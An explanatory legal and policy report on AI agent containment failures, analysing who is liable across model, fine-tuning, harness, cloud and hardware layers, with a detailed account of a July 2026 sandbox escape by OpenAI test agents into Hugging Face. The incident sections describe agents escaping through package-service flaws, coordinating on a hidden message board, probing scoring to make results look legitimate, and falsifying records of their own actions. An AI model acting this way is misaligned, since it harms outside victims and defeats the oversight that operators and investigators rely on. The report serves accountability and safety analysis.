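# AI containment failures across many firms: who can be held responsible, and under which law

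## What a containment failure is and why several firms are involved

An AI agent is a program built around a language model. It can run code, call other services and move files to pursue a goal that a person has given it. Firms that build or test agents usually run them in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a program from other systems. A containment failure occurs when an AI system acts outside the technical limits its operator set, for example by reaching the internet from a closed test. In the best-known case, in July 2026, two OpenAI models under test left their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

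Most of the relevant law is designed to hold a single party responsible for damage, but an AI agent seldom has a single maker. One firm may train the model, another may train it further, and a third may write the instructions and the surrounding software. The agent may then run on a rented virtual machine hosted on another firm's hardware. In this report, a "layer" is any one of these separately supplied parts.

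### What counts and what does not

Whether an event is a containment failure does not depend on anyone's intention. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, audited 22 published incidents and classed any action aimed at a resource outside the operator's approved set as out of scope, whatever the reason for it. Bouke counts such an action as an escape only if it also has an effect, so an action that the boundary stops is only an attempt. Under this test, one can call the July breach a containment failure and still agree with Klonick (2026), who denies in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that the lesson of the breach is that AI "went rogue". She blames self-serving hype for steering regulators toward the wrong fixes.

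A containment failure can occur when an AI system breaks through a boundary or when the boundary was already open. A commentary on Mondaq, a legal analysis site, contrasts the OpenAI models, which exploited an unknown software vulnerability, with models under test at Anthropic, which went through an opening somebody had left by mistake. The affected companies could not tell the difference. Both events count here because the operator intended the limit to be there. Cases where the operator never meant to set a limit do not count. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses "containment" more widely, to cover even what people do with a system's outputs, and observes that operators may grant broad access because it is useful or convenient. An agent that does damage with such access has not escaped containment in the sense used here, though its operator may have been careless.

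Three other kinds of event look similar to a containment failure. One is misuse, in which a person wants the harm. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) cites a suspected state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage against roughly thirty targets. The agent served its operators' purpose, and there are human intruders to pursue under the law. The categories can overlap, for example when an outsider plants an instruction on a web page that turns an innocent operator's agent against a third party.

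Theft of model weights is the copying of the file of numbers that stores what a model learned in training. The model does not have to be running, and the immediate victim is the firm that owns the file. Weights that a developer has published for anyone to download cannot be stolen.

An ordinary software fault does its damage within the access the program already had. In December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, received a routine bug-fix task, deleted the production environment and rebuilt it, causing a 13-hour outage. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) stress in *Signals in the Noise*, a study of how outsiders might detect loss of control over AI, that the system was working as designed, but they still regard the episode as a path to loss of control. It falls just outside the narrower definition of a containment failure, which the same deletion would have met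 if AWS had barred the agent from the production environment.

### The layers, from model to hardware

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) gives an example of a layered system. A financial analyst's agent uses a model from one provider, an add-on file with the results of extra training from the analyst's own firm, tools from independent suppliers, and a second agent that fetches documents. All of these run on cloud machines. Before the firm can trust the output, it has to verify which of these parts were used.

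**The model.** The developer, the firm that trained the original model, shapes the model's tendencies before anyone else does, such as how readily it refuses a request or whether it halts when a task proves impossible. What the developer sees later depends on how it distributes the model. If customers reach the model through the developer's servers, the developer can log each input and output against an account, but as Chocron and colleagues set out, it does not see the agent's tools, its computing environment or what it does to the outside world. If the developer releases an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, it cannot see what others do with copies on their own machines, and it cannot recall those copies. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) write in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that the developer knows its model's limitations and known failure modes but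 not its uses. Better testing would narrow that gap but not close it, because, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents*, some risks arise only after someone connects the model to particular tools in a particular environment.

**Fine-tuning** is further training of a finished model on a smaller body of data. The firm that does it, a downstream modifier, holds the weights and can change a great deal, including the refusals that the developer trained in. Bollinger and colleagues cite an analysis of 8,608 repositories of open-weight models with altered safety behaviour, in which the unmodified models complied with 19.2% of unsafe prompts and the modified versions with 80%. A modifier can compare the model before and after its own work but may know little about how the developer built the original. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) write in *Distinguishing Task-Specific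 and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that the developer, in turn, may not know that fine-tuning will happen or what it will be for. They add that nobody can afterwards separate the finished system cleanly into its original components.

**Prompts and harness.** The harness is the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools, instructions, memory and a loop in which to act. Schneier (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, places most of the practical control here and notes that smaller open models with sophisticated harnesses can match the performance of leading ones. Whoever runs the harness can keep the fullest record of an agent's conduct, including its inputs, outputs and tool calls. That firm also decides how many times the agent may try again, which affects the risk of escape. On Bouke's model, if each attempt carries a constant 1% chance of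 escape and the agent neither finishes nor gives up, the chance of at least one escape within *K* attempts is 1 − 0.99<sup>*K*</sup>, or about 10% for ten attempts and 63% for a hundred. The harness can also keep an agent running after a well-trained model has tried to stop. The firm running the harness does not know about faults that firms earlier in the supply chain found but did not disclose.

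A virtual machine is a simulated computer that shares physical hardware with others. A firm that rents one out knows who the customer claims to be, what configuration it ordered, for how many hours, and roughly how much power and bandwidth the work uses. The firm does not normally look at the customer's code or data, and *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of cloud companies as intermediaries in AI regulation, explains that this is by design. The firm can therefore close an account easily, but at the time of that study it could not pick out and disable one dangerous model without inspecting what the customer was running. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) says that monitoring what customers run on rented hardware may require new privacy-preserving technology, and that even then, monitoring at the necessary scale might be neither lawful nor commercially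 viable.

A cloud company and its customer each secure part of a rented sandbox. The cloud company typically guards the building, keeps customers' workloads apart and operates network firewalls, while the customer controls user access and manages the traffic in and out of its own machines. If an agent gets out through a flaw in the software that separates virtual machines, the weakness was the cloud company's, but if it gets out because nobody blocked outgoing traffic, the weakness was probably the customer's.

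The owner of the physical machines controls the premises, the firmware and the power switch. It can see how much power the machines use and what condition they are in, but this reveals little about what they are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. An agent that only uses a finished model would stand out even less. Often the same company owns the hardware and runs the cloud service. If the owner instead leases the hardware to a separate cloud company, it may know that company well but know nothing about that company's customers.

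### The five-firm case

Suppose Firm A releases an open-weight model and Firm B fine-tunes it. Firm C, the deployer, writes the prompts and harness and runs the resulting agent on a virtual machine rented from Firm D. Firm E owns the hardware. The agent leaves its sandbox and breaks into the systems of F, an outside company that has no contract with any of the five. F loses $10 million. Nobody at any of the firms told the agent to leave the sandbox or break into F's systems.

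A did not choose the tools, and by the time of the intrusion it had no way to withdraw the model. It will argue that the model is a general-purpose product with many lawful uses. Wang and colleagues describe a legal reluctance to blame the makers of such products; telephone makers, for example, are not held responsible for crimes that people plan by telephone. Wang and colleagues still reject a blanket exemption for upstream suppliers, who keep a good deal of control over what they release. B did not write the prompts, but it may have trained away the refusals that would have stopped the agent. C did not train the model and could not easily have discovered a tendency that neither A nor B disclosed. However, C chose the goal, the tools and the number of retries, and it looks like the most natural defendant.

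D and E did not know what was running. They can compare themselves to the telephone company in Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026), which transmits whatever its customers say and is not liable for the words. The comparison suits E better than D, because isolation is part of what D sells, and a telephone company does not promise to keep its callers isolated from one another.

These excuses could all be true at once. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why firms in such a chain do not learn of a risk: suppliers keep it confidential, suppliers do not know they have created it, or it comes from the interaction of several firms' work and appears only in use. They call the result "accountability fragmentation". For the regulated industries they study, they propose keeping the firm that uses the AI primarily responsible, while taking account of what each supplier contributed, knew and could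 have prevented.

Real cases vary in how closely they resemble this one, since many firms build several layers themselves. A laboratory that tests its own model in its own harness on its own machines has no other firm to blame. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes an intermediate case in which a Meta model reached another company's systems through a misconfiguration at a third-party testing firm. With business software that has a built-in agent, according to Bollinger and colleagues, the vendor may run the same agent for hundreds of clients and hold the combined records, while each client sees a filtered view of its own activity. The law may also affect how many layers separate firms control. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, warns that tougher liability might push AI companies to move into their customers' business.

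### The legal ideas

A *duty* is an obligation that the law places on one party for the benefit of others. It may come from a contract, a statute or the general law of civil wrongs, which often requires people to take reasonable care not to injure anyone they could foresee harming. F has no contract to rely on, so it must find a statute that binds one of the five firms or persuade a court that a company in F's position was a foreseeable victim. The foreseeability requirement helps A and E, because they were furthest from the event and harm to F was harder for them to foresee.

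*Breach* is a failure to do what the duty required. If the duty is to take reasonable care, a court compares the defendant's conduct with what a reasonable firm would have done in its place. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, identify two forms of breach that can apply to a deployer, which are negligent selection (choosing an agent without proper checks) and negligent supervision (failing to monitor or control it). C might commit either. It is much less clear what counts as reasonable for D, because a cloud company normally monitors little of what its customers do.

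*Causation* links the breach to the loss. Courts commonly ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct, and then whether the link is close enough to justify liability. The first test rules out few defendants, because F might have escaped harm without any one of A's model, B's changes, C's harness or the machines of D and E, though a defendant may reply that a substitute was available. Dividing the blame is also hard, as Bouke's arithmetic shows. He writes the chance of escape at each attempt as *e* = *a* × *b*, where *a* is the chance that the agent tries something out of scope and *b* is the chance that the environment lets it succeed. With *a* at 2% and *b* at 50%, *e* is 1%. Halving either number halves the result, and reducing either to zero prevents the escape, so neither has a natural percentage share. Training acts mostly on *a* and isolation mostly on *b*,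 though Bouke cautions that the two influence each other and that the formula does not separate causes. In his audit, the environment allowed an out-of-scope effect in 20 of 22 incidents, and in 13 the agent carried on when it could have stopped.

A victim who claims in *negligence* must prove that the defendant breached a duty of care. Under *strict liability* even a careful defendant can have to pay, although the victim must still prove causation and, in a claim about a product, usually a defect. Gabison and Xian explain that in the United States a person harmed by a product can claim against any link in the supply chain, while harm from a service usually leads to an inquiry into negligence. Software has features of both products and services. Supporters of strict liability argue that AI suppliers can often prevent accidents more cheaply than users can. Suppliers answer that they cannot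 price a risk that depends on what strangers later do with the product. Some proposals attach strict liability to an activity rather than a product. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, would draw on the existing American rule for exceptionally dangerous activities. A forum post, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, would hold whoever runs a model responsible, regardless of who made it or owns the hardware. Under the post's rule F would clearly have a claim against C, but the claim would help F little if C had no money, so ways of sharing a loss matter too.

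*Security law* here means three kinds of rule. Bans on unauthorised computer access punish intruders, and they generally depend on what a person knew or intended. Duties to secure systems require particular firms, often a system's operator or a product's maker, to take precautions. Duties to report incidents require a firm to notify an authority, a customer or the public, usually within a fixed time after it learns of the incident. In the five-firm case, there is no human intruder, the sandbox has two builders, and F may well be the first firm to learn of the intrusion.

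Legislators wrote most of these rules with one intruder, one system operator or one product in mind. Newer legislation recognises a chain of suppliers. The European Union's AI Act, as Gardhouse and colleagues describe it, distinguishes the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of an AI system and the deployer. But these three roles do not neatly match the five firms, and a company that only rents out machines fits none of them. Can rules of this kind apply to a failure that A to E all contributed to but none of them fully controlled or understood?

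## Finding out which firm controlled which part: the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Before anyone can apply a law to a containment failure, they have to establish which firm supplied each part of the system, which firm ran it, and what each firm knew while there was still time to act. In the Hugging Face breach, agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face and a few other services. The breach is unusually easy to study in this way because the developer, the victim and two of the suppliers have all published accounts. The accounts agree on most of the events but differ on whose part of the system was weak.

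### Who supplied and who ran each part

The main source on ownership is OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August 2026. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. It supplied the models, the harness and the prompts, and it ran the test environment. It had also switched off some of the safeguards that protect its public products, because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. The agents could install software through OpenAI's self-run copy of Artifactory, a package service made by the company JFrog. Outside OpenAI, the agents used accounts whose credentials were already public and an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had put on the internet.

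| Part | Supplier | Operator | What they knew, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, harness, prompts and test environment | OpenAI | OpenAI | Some staff saw disallowed internet access around 26 May; OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion on 20 July |
| Test tasks (ExploitGym) | The benchmark's authors | OpenAI | The authors had estimated that 30–40% of the target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way |
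| Package service (Artifactory) | JFrog | OpenAI | JFrog heard of one flaw on 6 July, and by 21 July of the flaw that let the agents out |
| Outside sandbox | Modal | A customer of Modal | Modal does not say when it or the customer learned of the agents' activity |
| Accounts with exposed credentials | Hugging Face and other services | The account holders | Nothing published shows that the holders knew; by 28 July OpenAI was notifying service owners |
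| Systems that the agents entered | Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Detected the intrusion in the days before 16 July; learned whose agents they were on 20 July |

JFrog and OpenAI each controlled part of how Artifactory worked. JFrog wrote the code that contained the flaws. OpenAI chose to make the service one of the few routes out of the test environment, gave many agents the same credential for it, and was responsible for installing updates. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) points out that a self-hosted copy takes more effort to monitor and update than the version JFrog runs for its customers. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) notes that, as the investigators understand it, JFrog did not design Artifactory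 to keep its users' activity separate. If so, OpenAI was relying on the software for a kind of isolation that JFrog had never offered.

The Modal customer's application ran code from anyone on the internet without requiring a login, which Modal says is never the default setting. Modal also says the agents stayed inside that customer's container and did not breach its platform. OpenAI repeats this assurance and does not dispute it. By both accounts, the weakness lay with the customer, whom neither company names.

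Less is public about the account holders. In a 28 July update to its public statement, OpenAI (2026) counted four accounts on four outside services. The agents used one as a relay and staging point and another to store data, and they only read from the other two. OpenAI refers to the most heavily used service only as "Organization 1". The agents also found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset. Whoever published those credentials made the intrusion easier, but it may not have been the users themselves.

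Two other suppliers are easy to overlook. One is the group that wrote ExploitGym. According to Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the group had no part in running the test. But it had supplied some tasks that nobody could solve as intended, and Redwood Research reports that these tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. The group had published an estimate of how many such tasks there were, so OpenAI could have known about the problem.

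The other is whoever owned the machines. Hugging Face's timeline describes the test as running on OpenAI's own infrastructure, but OpenAI's report mentions a managed cloud service and a "public cloud environment", which suggests that an outside company owned at least some of the hardware. OpenAI does not name that company, so the hardware's owner is not publicly identified even in this well-documented case. Nothing published suggests that the company did anything wrong.

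### What each firm knew, and when

OpenAI traces the first sign to 20 April, when agents wrote a file of their own to Artifactory. In May, agents in training runs began leaving messages for one another there. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet through Artifactory, and others, in unrelated research, had used exposed tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face. At about the same time, more than six weeks before the intrusion, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and some of the disallowed internet access.

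On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's security staff, who traced the activity to an ExploitGym test. On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. The agents went on using Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. After another alert on 5 July, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of the service. OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it and, on 6 July, told JFrog about the flaw behind the compromise. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July. According to Redwood Research, its researchers then launched tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for days.

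JFrog could not have prevented the intrusion by acting on the notice of 6 July, because from 8 July the agents escaped through a different flaw that neither company knew about. OpenAI had reported that flaw too by its public statement on 21 July. JFrog presents the episode as a success for fast repair and writes that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after "the first security event", which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's dates. If JFrog means the discovery of 5 July, agents still escaped through the rebuilt service on 8 July. If it means an alert on 19 July, OpenAI responded the next day by blocking the research environment's access to Artifactory, which it later removed altogether.

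The agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company said it had informed law enforcement and that an autonomous agent system had carried out the intrusion. It did not know who was behind the agents, or whether they ran on a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or on an open-weight model.

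On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had affected its data. Two days later an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems, but nobody yet connected that activity with Hugging Face.

The two companies made the connection on 20 July by comparing records. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the intrusion. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server, and the same storage account, in its own investigation. OpenAI published its statement the next day. It had identified its own agents nine days after the first entry into Hugging Face's production systems.

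How much OpenAI knew before 11 July depends on whose knowledge counts as the company's. A team had seen disallowed internet access in May, and the staff on call knew in June that a test was using Artifactory as a route into the network. By 5 July responders knew the service was compromised. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not then realise that the agents had a message board or understand why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company "missed and failed to act on". OpenAI concedes only that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

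OpenAI also says that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This would help a claimant because it implies that OpenAI could have prevented the breach, but it does not show that a reasonable firm would already have had such monitoring in July. No one outside OpenAI has published a check of the claim.

### The scale, and what outsiders could check

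METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Redwood Research estimates that roughly 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, and most or all of the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public product. According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. It found that the agents had accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently related to the test.

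Hugging Face could reconstruct so much because, while stopping the intrusion, it recovered some of the agents' logs from the sandbox of Modal's customer. It could tell from those logs what the agents had done, but not reliably why. It inferred that they wanted to steal the test solutions. METR, which had the agents' written reasoning, concluded that they had already worked out how to produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so that they could make their results look legitimate. A victim with good forensic skills can therefore establish most of what the agents did and still be wrong about their purpose, because only the firm that ran them has the records that show it.

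The outside review had its own limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the period under review as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts the investigators read date from 7 July or later, and the investigators mention the June events only briefly. The review's scope excluded the May training incidents, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR says it noted in the text any redaction important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

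The three investigators also had far more material than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. According to Redwood Research, these agents made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them. The findings are therefore more reliable on the broad course of events than on any single agent's motives.

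The choice of dates is the more serious limit for a question of liability. The review gives independent evidence of what the agents did in one week, but almost none of what OpenAI's staff saw in May, why the staff on call let the test continue in June, or who approved the restart on 7 July and on what information. On those points the public has only OpenAI's own account. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the exact prompt is missing too. Redwood Research describes the prompt as telling each agent to use one specified vulnerability and warning that any other approach would fail.

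### Other incidents that came to light in 2026

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. The runs took place in or around a test environment belonging to Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. The prompt said the models had no internet access, but they did. Anthropic attributes this to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" and says neither firm knew of the error.

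The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, had found all three by the next day, and notified Irregular and the organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything, and the victims' logs played no part in the discovery. If Anthropic had not kept transcripts and reviewed them, these two victims might never have learned whose model had entered their systems.

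Anthropic's description of the fault has shifted. In July it called the events closer to "a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, which is how well a model's conduct matches what its developer intends. It said it would approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That statement describes how the firm plans to run its repairs and is not an admission of fault.

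By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had attributed the internet access to a misconfiguration in a third party's environment and said that Anthropic's internal security had not contributed. The company accepted more blame for the models' behaviour, naming two alignment failures: the models had explained away evidence that their targets were real, and they had been willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. In a later assessment, Anthropic raised the count to four incidents, all in tests that the same partner had built.

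Irregular accepts part of this. It says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that, through human error, the name of a fictional target company matched a real internet domain. It also acknowledged that it had "unintentionally" given models access to the internet, according to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site. An OpenAI model being tested with Irregular attacked a real website in similar circumstances. OpenAI likewise attributes the access to a misconfiguration, and part of its account relies on an investigation by Irregular, the firm whose environment had failed. The Meta case that the Cloud Security Alliance describes has the same structure.

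The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran one security challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that AISI had deliberately provided internet access and disabled some of the safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI had built into their models, and had not explicitly told the agents what they must not do online.

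This was probably not a containment failure by the definition used here, since AISI had set no technical limit on going online. But it raises the same problem of attribution. AISI chose the task and the network settings, while the developers had shaped how the models would behave and had presumably agreed to the reduced safeguards. Anthropic points out that its model "had been deliberately given internet access", which places that decision with AISI, but it also discusses the two alignment failures in connection with this incident.

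In all these cases, the firm that ran the test environment was the obvious first suspect. That firm was also the developer only in the Hugging Face case. In the other cases, the developer and the firm running the test environment each held records that the other needed. Anthropic acknowledges that carefully checking the internet access paths before its tests with Irregular would have helped expose the mistake sooner. It now asks outside testers to verify that the sandbox is closed before every evaluation, and to phrase limits as instructions rather than as descriptions of the environment.

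### How to map control

An investigator can work through the following steps after any containment failure. The order matters because the earliest evidence is the easiest to lose.

1. Preserve the evidence before repairing anything. This means copies of the affected machines, the stored messages and the exact model weights. When OpenAI took Artifactory offline on 5 July it kept the old storage, whereas the rebuilt service started empty. The investigator also needs logs that the agents could not alter. METR found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined, agents had falsified some of the record of their own actions, though only on a small scale.

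2. Follow the activity back from the victim to the machine that ran the agent. The victim's access logs are the starting point, but they may lead only to an intermediary such as Modal's customer. The next set of logs then has to come from that intermediary or from the service that hosts it.

3. Identify who was using the machine. A cloud company holds account, payment and address records. Stolen credentials can mislead at this stage, because they point to an account holder who had nothing to do with the agent.

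4. Identify the model, its version and every firm that changed it. The evidence lies in version histories, fine-tuning records and logs of the model's inputs and outputs, together with a note of which safeguards were on. The agents' behaviour is not enough, as Hugging Face discovered.

5. For each layer, record separately who made it, who configured it and who could have stopped it. Contracts show what the firms agreed, while configuration files and their change histories show what they did. At Irregular the two had come apart over a single setting.

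6. Draw up a dated record of what each person knew. Useful documents include alerts, the notes of staff on call, approvals to restart and notices to suppliers. Old versions of public statements belong here too. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, observes that a dated correction preserves what an organisation knew and what changed.

7. Test the suspected causes. Anthropic is rerunning its models with targeted changes to the environment, to see which of them alter the behaviour. According to The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, METR also wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents, and ideally to retrain a model without part of its data. For such tests an investigator needs the weights, harness, prompts and environment together, and for some of them the training data as well.

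OpenAI could complete most of these steps for Hugging Face in little more than a month because it had nearly everything it needed, including the models, the transcripts, the test environment and the staff who had handled the alerts. Once it suspected its own agents, it needed only a few matching records from Hugging Face to confirm the link. It also chose to publish what it found, though it may be able to keep confidential some of the work done by outside experts its lawyers retained, including the security company CrowdStrike.

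In the five-firm case, the same work would probably stall early. F's logs might lead to a virtual machine at D, and D could name C as its customer, though perhaps only under a court order. C's logs would then be the most important evidence, but C might have none unless some rule required it to keep them. Without them, nobody could establish what C had asked the agent to do, or whether C had seen warnings and carried on. A would have no transcripts either, because it released only the weights. Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts for further incidents, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, but nobody could do a similar search for other victims of A's model.

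An investigator could partly determine A's and B's shares. A's weights are public, so if C had kept its copy of B's version and the rest of its setup, the investigator could run both models in C's harness and compare how often each tried to leave the sandbox. If B's version tried far more often, that would be good evidence that fine-tuning had raised the risk. The investigator would still need training records that only B holds to learn what in B's data had raised it and whether B could have foreseen this. B might also be an anonymous account on a site that hosts models.

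The missing evidence between D and E would be technical. If the agent had crossed the boundary between virtual machines, D's logs might show it. But to tell whether the fault was in D's software or E's firmware, an investigator would need the state of the physical machine at that moment, which a routine restart could have erased. F would then have a proven loss of $10 million and the name of D's customer, but no reliable account of what the other firms had contributed.

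## Testing whether existing public law reaches the incident: hacking statutes, nuisance and unfair competition

A public authority can demand records that a victim such as F might never see. But the main American hacking statute requires proof of intent, and in a containment failure nobody intended the intrusion. In November 2026, California instead sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach under state public nuisance and unfair competition laws. Those laws cover how a business behaves and what it tells the public, so the state may not have to prove that anyone meant to break in.

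### The hacking statute, element by element

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress first passed in 1984, is mainly a criminal statute, but it also lets some victims sue. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, listed what a victim must prove under the provision on obtaining information. The defendant must have intentionally accessed a "protected" computer, without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, and obtained information by doing so. The loss must reach $5,000 within a year.

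Most of this is easy to show for the July intrusion. Protected computers include any computer used in interstate commerce, which covers almost every server on the internet. The agents downloaded private code, so they obtained information. Hugging Face had not authorized their access, and credentials in a public dataset do not amount to permission.

The loss is not in much doubt either. Above the Law's *OpenAI's New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own*, a commentary on a legal news site, points out that Hugging Face had to rebuild servers, replace its secrets and hire forensic specialists. F would also pass the $5,000 threshold, though it might not recover its whole $10 million. The statute defines loss as the cost of responding to the intrusion and restoring systems, plus revenue lost while a service was interrupted. Damage to F's reputation, or the value of a secret that the agent copied,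 would be harder to fit within that definition.

Access is harder to establish. The Supreme Court has defined it as entering a computer system or a particular part of one, which the agents clearly did. But the statute punishes "whoever" gains access, which covers people and companies but not software. A claimant would have to argue that the firm running the agents entered Hugging Face's systems through them. That argument is plausible when the firm wrote the agents' instructions, ran them for its own purposes and had no customer directing them. The claimant would still have to prove that the firm entered the systems intentionally.

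### Why intent is the obstacle

OpenAI wanted its agents to break into only the programs supplied for the test, and it had set up a boundary to keep them there. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that a human who knowingly exploited a previously unknown flaw to enter another organisation's systems would be committing a crime. In July the agents themselves exploited such a flaw, and nothing published suggests that anyone at OpenAI knew at the time.

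Some lawyers have tried to get round this by using the statute's provisions on damage. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, focus on one that covers a person who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation and as a result "recklessly causes damage". They argue that a company might be reckless if it ran a highly capable model on hacking tasks with the safeguards off and a link to outside networks. A court could well agree, but recklessness in that provision applies only to the damage, and the access must still be intentional. The blogger seldo, in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, makes the same objection to every version of the offence that might apply here. The wording supports this objection, since even the version that requires no fault over the damage requires intentional access.

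The precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite have the same limit. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program, or worm, spread through university, government and military computers and did far more damage than he had expected. Morris had designed the worm to enter other people's machines and released it onto the internet himself. Those facts answer Schneier, who asks how OpenAI's case differs, since the worm was also an experiment that escaped the lab. The court held that prosecutors had to prove Morris intended the access, but not that he intended the harm. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a carmaker deliberately sent a software update to its customers' vehicles, and again only the damage was accidental.

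Above the Law argues that the models were trying to get into Hugging Face on purpose, and that the statute is concerned with that purpose. It still concludes that OpenAI and its staff have a very good case that they are not criminally responsible, partly because removing a model's safeguards is standard practice in tests of this kind. seldo objects that attributing the intention to the model amounts to granting it personhood. The argument also has a gap, because although a company ordinarily answers for what its employees intend in the course of their work, a court would need a new rule to treat a model like an employee.

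### Whether earlier incidents could supply the intent

By late 2026 no firm testing hacking agents could claim that an escape was unimaginable. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that published incidents place this kind of harm within what a deployer "knows or ought to know". They add that a deployer cannot avoid liability by pointing to the unpredictability of one agent's conduct, because that unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk. This argument is strong in negligence, where foreseeability matters, but much weaker under the hacking statute. In 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in the provision on obtaining information, because it wanted to reach people who clearly meant to enter somebody else's system. A firm that thought an escape likely, and took precautions against it, does not obviously have that intent.

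Anthropic's figures illustrate the difficulty of establishing intention. Six intrusions in 141,006 test runs is about one in 23,500, so nobody starting a single run would expect one. A firm that knew this rate and carried out another 141,006 runs under the same conditions should expect about six more intrusions, and if the runs were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 99.8%. But criminal law does not usually treat this kind of statistical near-certainty as intention. For example, the law does not regard a builder as intending a death even if the builder is almost sure that somebody will die during a very large project.

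A prosecutor would have a better case if staff knew that a particular agent was inside someone else's system and left it running, because they would then be choosing to continue the access. Nothing published shows that anyone at OpenAI knew the agents were in Hugging Face's production systems and left them running. The staff who saw disallowed internet access in May, and the misuse of Artifactory in June and July, had warning of an escape. That is good evidence that they were careless, but it doesn't show that they knew about a break-in.

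Those warnings also reached different people. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to combine what a company's employees separately knew, though other courts have been wary of the idea. Even if a court allowed this for OpenAI, combining several people's partial knowledge would not establish an intention that none of them had.

In June 2026, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 directed the Attorney General to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to access computers illegally, but an executive order cannot change what makes that access illegal. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record the risk assessment and which staff approved the decision before they switch off any safeguard. Such a record could help to rebut an allegation of recklessness, but it would also show a prosecutor what those staff knew.

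### The British statute

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 leads to much the same result. Section 1, its basic offence, applies when a person causes a computer to perform a function with intent to secure access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The intent need not be aimed at any particular computer, but OpenAI intended its agents to gain access only to programs on the test targets, and that access was authorised.

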